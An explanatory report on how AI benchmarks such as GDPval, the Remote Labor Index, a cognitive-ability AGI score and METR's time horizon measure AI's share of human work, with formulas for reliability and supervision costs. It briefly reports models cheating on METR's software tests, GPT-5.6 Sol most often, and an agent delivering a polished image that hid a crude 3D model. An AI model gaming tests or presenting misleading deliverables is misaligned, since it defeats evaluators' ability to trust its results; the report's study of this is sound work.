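Even full parity on these tasks wouldn't amount to parity in a job. One GDPval task is to prepare a quote for a possible client of a medical equipment maker, using the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. An account manager doing this at work might first have to find out that the client has asked for the wrong product, or remember that a colleague promised a discount last year. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, and it gives all the instructions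 at the start.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 with less complete instructions, cutting the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average by leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on these versions and had particular trouble working out the context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on tests like GDPval would not mean that AI could do whole digital professions. They expect people in those jobs to spend less time producing work themselves and more time delegating it and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents.

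### Acceptance by a client

Someone who hires a freelancer usually gets one piece of work and has to decide whether it's what she paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tries to reproduce that decision with 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include architectural drawings, product designs, animations, music and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost under $200.

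Each AI gets the client's brief and the project files, and has to produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's version. The AI passes if most of them judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agree about 94 percent of the time, much more often than GDPval's judges do, perhaps because many of the failures were obvious. One AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and others produced houses that looked different from one view to the next.

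The best system in the original test, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2 percent. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported that the top score had risen to 16.1 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the American government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page now lists Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent.

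Some of that rise probably comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little useful software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI also criticised each draft so that the first could revise it. The newer conditions are a fairer test, but the change makes it hard to tell how much of the jump from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is due to better models.

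In February 2026 the top scores were about 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index and 74 percent on GDPval. The two pass marks are quite similar, even though the first is based on client acceptance and the second on expert judges. In both, people compare AI's work with a professional's, and work that is equally good gets credit. Client acceptance does add a minimum standard, so an AI can't pass just because the human version was poor too. But that standard can't explain much of the gap, because the freelancers' work was generally good enough to sell.

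Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of visual and audio work, at which current models are weaker. The Remote Labor Index projects also take people about four times as long on average. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as specific kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web search. They argue that success at these tasks shows how AI could help people, but not whether it could complete a project from start to finish. Someone would have to apply both benchmarks' pass marks to the same work to find out how much the pass mark matters.

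A publisher can also choose tasks because they are hard or valuable. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect AI to earn the most, and excluded government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent in November 2026. The test covers different work from GDPval, so this score isn't evidence against GDPval's 74 percent.

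A low pass rate can also hide progress. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, so Mazeika and colleagues also compared the AI systems with one another. They found steady improvement even while almost every project failed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once. If the same is true of design and video, many projects could approach the pass mark together, and the automation rate could rise quickly after a long period near zero. This is speculative, since the study covered only text.

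The Remote Labor Index doesn't cover all remote work either. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an AI could score 100 percent and still be worse than people at the excluded work.

An employer can apply a similar standard to its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the scoring criteria on average. But meeting two thirds of a task's requirements doesn't necessarily mean finishing it. When Epoch later tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee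 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch is one small employer, but its results show why a partial score shouldn't be read as the share of tasks completed.

### Similarity to human cognitive abilities

The last kind of pass mark is based on mental abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of research on test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a score of 100 percent means AGI.

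| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each broad ability is made up of narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The tests resemble those psychologists give people, and many are easy for an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every broad ability equally to reward breadth.

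Those weights don't reflect what employers pay for. An accountant may need mathematics every day and never have to judge musical rhythm, but auditory processing, which includes rhythm, counts as much as mathematics in the score. The score also leaves out specialised knowledge, such as how to file a particular country's tax return. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they don't measure economically valuable know-how or directly predict automation.

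Adding up the points also treats strength in one ability as making up for weakness in another, which often isn't true at work. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. An AI with the same gap could get full marks for everything else and reach 90 percent, but it would be like an employee who forgets each evening everything he learned that day. He could do some tasks if someone wrote out the background for him every morning, but he could hold few jobs.

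GPT-5's results on three of these tests in 2025 show how a cognitive score differs from a share of work. It scored 57 percent for cognitive abilities, OpenAI put its win rate on GDPval at 39 percent, and it completed 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is rough because the tests used different settings and tools, but 57 percent would still greatly overstate the share of human work that GPT-5 could do.

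### Cost, supervision and errors

Karnofsky's wage description requires AI to do the tasks unaided and at about the cost of employing people. None of the four pass marks tests all of this, and they treat mistakes differently too:

| Pass mark | Cost | Human supervision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among people | Not included | Rated on a separate scale | Matter if they lower AI's rank |
| Expert preference (GDPval) | Estimated separately | Full instructions at the start, then no help | A weak report and a dangerous one both count as one loss |
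| Client acceptance (Remote Labor Index) | Measured separately | A complete brief at the start, then no human help | A serious flaw fails the whole project |
| Cognitive abilities | Not included | Not included | Invented facts lower the score for memory retrieval |

The cost of AI's work depends heavily on who has to check it. If we ignore checking, GPT-5 did GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who has the AI try once, checks the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

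T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the AI takes, R is the time she needs to review its work, w is the probability that the work is good enough, and H is the time she would need to do the task herself. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent as w, the expert would work only 1.12 times as fast as she would without AI.

If the win rate w rose to 50 percent and nothing else changed, she would work about 1.3 times as fast. Even an AI whose work was always good enough would make her only about 3.6 times as fast if she still checked everything. Below a win rate of about 28 percent, using the AI would slow her down. Reviewing probably gets quicker with practice, and the formula leaves out the harm a disastrous mistake could do. Still, the estimate suggests that saving a lot of time depends on people being able to trust the work without a full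 review.

The Remote Labor Index has its own measure of cost, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation". It is how much less the whole set of projects would cost if buyers used the cheapest acceptable version of each, whether a person or an AI made it. If no AI produces an acceptable version of a project, its price stays the same. Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5. If every attempt cost that much and 15.8 percent passed, each success would cost about $950, compared with $633 for the average freelance project. The real computing cost should be lower, because the Center set the limit so that most attempts would finish below it. But checking which attempts succeeded would add to the cost.

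People are still needed to judge whether the AI's work is acceptable. The Center built an AI judge, but it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge can notice only by opening the model. The Remote Labor Index comes closest of the four to Karnofsky's word "unaided", since no person helps the AI once it has the brief. But a business that used AI this way would still need someone to catch the failures.

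Morris and colleagues deliberately separate supervision from ability. They describe six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully independent agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one. A hospital could use a system with Expert-level ability as a consultant and leave every decision to a doctor. Morris and colleagues would still rate that system Expert, but it would meet Karnofsky's description only if it could have done the work without the doctor.

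The biggest weakness of using preference as a pass mark may be that the headline rate treats all losses alike, whether the work was usable or could have done serious damage. OpenAI asked further experts to look at the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29 percent of its attempts as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent as catastrophic, a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. In another 23 percent, they preferred the AI's version. The remaining attempts, roughly half, were usable but weaker than the professional's work.

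If an AI lost half of its comparisons and its failures were split in the same way, about one in seven of its outputs would be unusable, and one or two in a hundred would be catastrophic. Newer models may do better, but an accountant who ruined a client once in every hundred jobs would soon be out of work, no matter how good the other ninety-nine jobs were.

A pass mark can account for this by making certain errors an automatic failure. IBTimes UK describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, on which work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. That rule makes sense for legal documents but would be too strict for a first sketch of a logo. A published basket of jobs would therefore need different pass marks for different tasks, with the strictest for work where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

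Mann's hiring test doesn't require these standards to be set in advance, because an employer who has worked with an agent for three months can weigh its price, the time spent supervising it and the damage from its mistakes together. But each trial takes months and produces only one employer's judgment about one job, so measuring half of the economy this way would be slow.

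## What does METR's 50 percent time horizon measure?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects an AI to succeed half the time. METR can test a new model in as little as a week or two because it uses tasks that a computer can mark.

### How METR measures it

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original study used 170 tasks, and the current suite, which METR (2026) calls Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 come from a set called HCAST, five are research-engineering problems from another set, RE-Bench, and 66 are small software actions that take a person less than a minute.

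One of the easiest tasks is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rules, takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions.

METR then measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is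 two and a half.

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. One of the paper's main authors explained in a later note for METR that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If METR had treated a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours, its task lengths would have been longer, and so would the horizons. METR estimates the length of tasks that have no timed attempts.

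Next, the AI tries each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a score, the AI passes by reaching a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model may have cheated.

Finally, METR plots the AI's success against the logarithm of task length and fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which falls from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues gave similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of nine, for example, counted a third as much as a task that was alone in its family, so the whole family counted as three tasks.

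### The formula, and the horizon at other success rates

The curve has the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the predicted probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the AI's 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit each AI's results. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It has nothing to do with the σ in the formula for shares of spending.

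With natural logarithms, the equation simplifies to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, whatever the value of β. To find the horizon at another success rate, we solve for t. Taking the reciprocal of both sides and subtracting 1 gives

1/p − 1 = (t ÷ h)^β

and so

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes when METR reran the original tasks on its newer testing software. For an 80 percent success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so if β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of 59 minutes, or about 15 minutes.

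A β of 1 is a reasonable round number, though it's at the high end. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. According to the formula, a ratio of four means that β is 1, and a ratio of six means that β is about 0.77. The choice makes a real difference to what the same 59 minutes implies:

| Success rate | Horizon if β is 1 | Horizon if β is 0.77 |
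|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 4 hours | About 6 hours |
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, and h and β determine that whole curve. If a new model does better than an older one only on very hard tasks, its fitted curve can be flatter, and its 80 percent horizon can be shorter even though it is no worse at easy tasks.

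### Half of the tasks, or a half chance on each?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, places the meaning of a two-hour horizon somewhere between two extremes: that the AI can always do half of all two-hour tasks and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on every one of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be a third plus a sixth, or one half.

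"Every time" means in every attempt METR ran. If an AI had a 90 percent chance of success on each of six attempts, it would still pass all six a little more than half the time. GPT-5 is therefore probably less reliable than it looks on some of the tasks where it always succeeded.

The split matters when converting a time horizon into a share of tasks covered, because the same 50 percent success rate can mean coverage above or below 50 percent. A company that needs a task done right on every attempt could give GPT-5 only about a third of these tasks. If the company can easily tell good work from bad, it could let GPT-5 keep trying and would eventually get usable work on about two thirds.

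### Two hours of whose time?

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work without supervision. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one attempt where a person would iterate. An AI with a two-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

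An AI also can't get a longer horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem. A long task is more like fixing faults in a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

METR times skilled people who come to each task with little or no background, and compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who has worked on a program for years already knows where everything is in the code and why colleagues wrote it that way, so they can do the same job in much less time.

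Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of changes to METR's own code, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee gets done in a day.

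In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR relies on a very small, biased sample of its own peers for the human times. These are good reasons not to take any particular horizon literally, but they are weaker objections to the finding that horizons have grown quickly, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same.

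The objection is more serious if the errors differ between short and long tasks. The current suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR has timed people on only five of them and has estimated the lengths of the rest. Tom Cunningham, who works with METR, has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could make recent progress look faster or slower than it was.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

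METR's headline figures are for software and closely related work. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an AI has to work with what appears on a screen. An AI with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. The note for METR also estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for real-world coffee-making at about two minutes.

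METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Calculating a single figure for "AI's time horizon" would therefore require a rule for combining the horizons of different fields, just as calculating the coverage share requires weights.

Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. METR later found that AI also succeeds substantially less often when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

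OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that need four to eight. If we treat each range as a single length near its middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a public model on its own task suite in February.

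Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. They may also reflect how long its own researchers would take, and because those researchers know the work well, this would make the horizons shorter than METR's for the same ability. But the gap between the two sets of horizons is so large that the tidiness of METR's tasks probably explains some of it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that the gap is growing.

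OpenAI's results also differ a lot between kinds of research work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A researcher deciding what to delegate would learn more from these percentages than from any average horizon.

### Recent values and how fast they grow

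The first five rows of this table come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, so its later figures for those models may differ slightly.

| Model | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
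| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, to tell where the model's ability runs out. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is good evidence that its horizon is longer than its predecessors', but not of how much longer.

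Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so a model's result can depend on a few attempts. The same article reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

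The growth rate is easier to estimate than any single horizon because many errors affect all models in the same direction and cancel out when we compare them. For example, if the suite's hour-long tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon goes up. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

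Growth has probably been faster since then, but how much faster depends partly on the tasks. Here are METR's doubling times from January 2026:

| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old results for the earliest models |
| Models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons that double every 196 days grow about 3.6-fold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models were the same. Most of the change came from the tasks and chance differences between runs, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecast that uses the 89-day figure therefore depends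 on METR's choice of tasks as well as how much AI has improved.

METR has begun to use other kinds of tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account of it in MIT Technology Review. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. METR's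 staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer software tasks should help METR tell the best models apart. They won't show whether AI's judgment is improving as fast as its software skills, because work that requires judgment, like designing a useful evaluation, is hard to score automatically.

### From a horizon to a milestone

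Every model has a 50 percent time horizon, whereas a milestone such as "AI can do half of paid work" has either been reached or not. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds. The success rate is fixed at 50 percent, and the task length varies from model to model. To turn the time horizon into a milestone, someone has to choose a length and say which tasks it applies to.

The time horizon at which an AI would succeed at half of all work depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose people in an economy divide their working hours equally among tasks that take 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours, and that an AI follows METR's curve on all of them, with β equal to 1. With a one-hour horizon, the AI would succeed at 39 percent of the work, counted by hours. A two-hour horizon would raise this to 50 percent, and a four-hour horizon to 61 percent. If every task took four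 times as long, the AI would need an eight-hour horizon to succeed at half the work.

So the right length depends on how work divides into tasks, and nobody has measured that for a whole economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much working time goes into tasks above a given length, using METR's task suite and OpenAI's GDPval among its sources. Both were built to test AI, so their mix of long and short tasks may differ from that of real jobs.

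Weighting the work by pay would add another complication. The note for METR points out that OpenAI found no relation between a job's pay and how often AI succeeded at it on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices. If higher prices mostly reflect longer hours, AI should have done worse on the expensive jobs. The note acknowledges having no explanation for why it didn't.

In the invented economy, quadrupling the horizon from one hour to four raised coverage by only 22 percentage points. Real gains could be smaller, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways and take up more of someone's time each time it does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five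 hours.

The meaning of the scale also becomes less clear as the tasks get longer. People usually work with others on projects that last months, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with a manager's regular advice, or it might be able to do it alone. METR has no tasks that distinguish between these possibilities.

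Kwa and colleagues used one month, or 167 working hours, as a reference point when they extrapolated their trend. They wrote that AI with this horizon could automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if the results carry over to real work. They didn't claim that it would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might make an enormous difference to software engineers but could still fail at two-minute tasks in a kitchen. How much the rest of the economy changed would depend on how far it could grow while people still had to do the work that AI can't.

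## Is a 50 percent success rate the right place to draw the line?

METR uses 50 percent as its main threshold because that success rate is the easiest to estimate reliably, as Ord explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Someone deciding whether to hand work over to AI cares more about how much trouble the failures will cause, and may need a far higher success rate.

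The statistical argument for using 50 percent is that METR's curve is steepest there. If β is 1, lowering the required success rate from 50 to 49 percent lengthens the horizon by only 4 percent, while lowering it from 99 to 98 percent doubles it. An error of one percentage point in the measured success rate therefore affects a 99 percent horizon much more than a 50 percent one.

METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its whole suite contains. An AI that fails one time in a hundred would fail only about three of the 300, and if the tasks were too alike, they might not include the kind that causes the failures. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them were impossible to pass, no AI could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured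 as zero.

METR can also point out that its 80 and 50 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. One of the study's main authors has called the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

### The case for a higher threshold

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours or more, and some commentators concluded that AI had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an "arbitrary" 50 percent success rate. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if we require 80 percent success, and more if we require 95. He thinks reliability is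 the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of 50 percent horizons doesn't address it at all.

He is right that the suite still has room at higher success rates, but METR has too few tasks to replace the 50 percent graph with an accurate 95 percent one.

Ho (2025) made a similar objection a year earlier in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an article for Epoch AI. He asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Part of his answer was that real tasks often need a success rate of 95 percent or more. The best model at the time had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour, but METR's curve implied that its 99 percent horizon was less than a minute. Ho admitted that he didn't know what the right rate was in general, which weakened his argument.

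His other two reasons have nothing to do with the threshold. One is that horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. He cites Tamay Besiroglu's rough calculation that a test based on chess would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days. The other is that AI often lacks the context for a job. To write an email following up on a conversation, it would have to know what people said, and perhaps how keen the sender really was. An AI with a 99 percent horizon of an hour on METR's self-contained tasks could still be unable to write that email.

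METR accepts much of the objection. In the same January note, it warned that a 50 percent horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. It also said that some tasks, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect, need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating.

### When checking and retrying are cheap

In a comment under Marcus's article, one reader says the value of an AI that succeeds half the time depends on whether someone checks its work. Developers who review the work and keep only what is good may find the AI transformative, but a company that sends the work straight to customers would find it a disaster.

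A simple calculation shows where the difference comes from. In the GDPval estimate by Patwardhan and colleagues, an expert let the AI try once and did the task herself if it failed. Suppose instead that a programmer keeps asking for new attempts, which cost almost nothing, until one passes. She needs H minutes to write the code herself and R minutes to check an attempt. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, she will need 1 ÷ p attempts on average. The AI saves her time if

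R ÷ p < H, or p > R ÷ H

A programmer could do a job herself in an hour, or have an AI retry it until an attempt succeeds. If she can check each attempt in three minutes by running tests, any success rate above 5 percent saves her time, and at 50 percent she spends six minutes checking on average. If she has to read the code line by line for 40 minutes, the AI saves her time only if its success rate is above 67 percent. At 50 percent she would spend an average of 80 minutes checking work she could have done in 60.

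Now suppose nobody checks, and that each failure does as much damage as L minutes of work would put right. The AI is worth using if the expected damage is less than the time it saves:

(1 − p)L < H, or p > 1 − H ÷ L

If a failed one-hour task takes 50 hours to fix, an unsupervised AI has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to save time overall. If the fix takes two hours, a 50 percent success rate is enough to break even. So unsupervised work doesn't always need high reliability, though work that people would pay a professional to do often will.

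The calculation for the programmer assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success, which isn't true in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task were unanimous, meaning that the AI succeeded every time or failed every time. Only about 60 percent would have been unanimous if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's kind of curve predicts.

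Retrying is therefore less useful than the formula suggests. Someone whose AI has failed at a task twice should probably do it herself.

### Ord's half-life model

Since METR can't measure success at 99 percent directly, researchers have tried to infer it from how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord proposed a simple explanation, in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, however far it has already got. The minutes measure how long a person would need for the task.

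Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an AI's 50 percent horizon is like a half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

p = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50 percent chance of doing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two days' work. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many steps and that failing at any of them ruins the whole attempt. An AI that often noticed and repaired its mistakes wouldn't fit this description.

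To find the horizon at another success rate, we solve for t:

t = h × ln p ÷ ln(1/2)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's curve puts its horizon at 19 minutes for 80 percent success and 51 seconds for 99 percent. If β is 1, METR's logistic curve gives 15 minutes and about 36 seconds. Ord found that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well overall. He preferred his own because it needs only one number for each AI, while METR's needs two.

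Ord's model also gives an estimate of how long people would wait for 99 percent reliability. In the model, a 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of a 50 percent horizon, and growing 70-fold takes just over six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon does. If they double every 89 days, as METR found for models since 2024, the delay is about a year and a half.

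This assumes that horizons at every level grow at the same rate. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord adds that they would if developers kept reducing the risk of failure by the same factor at every point in a task. Halving the risk throughout the task doubles every horizon, whether or not the risk is constant.

People don't fit the model as well. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. People may be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, though Ord notes that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

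### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change over time. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

p = (1/2)^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, an AI's risk of failing falls the longer it works on the task without failing. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model he tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

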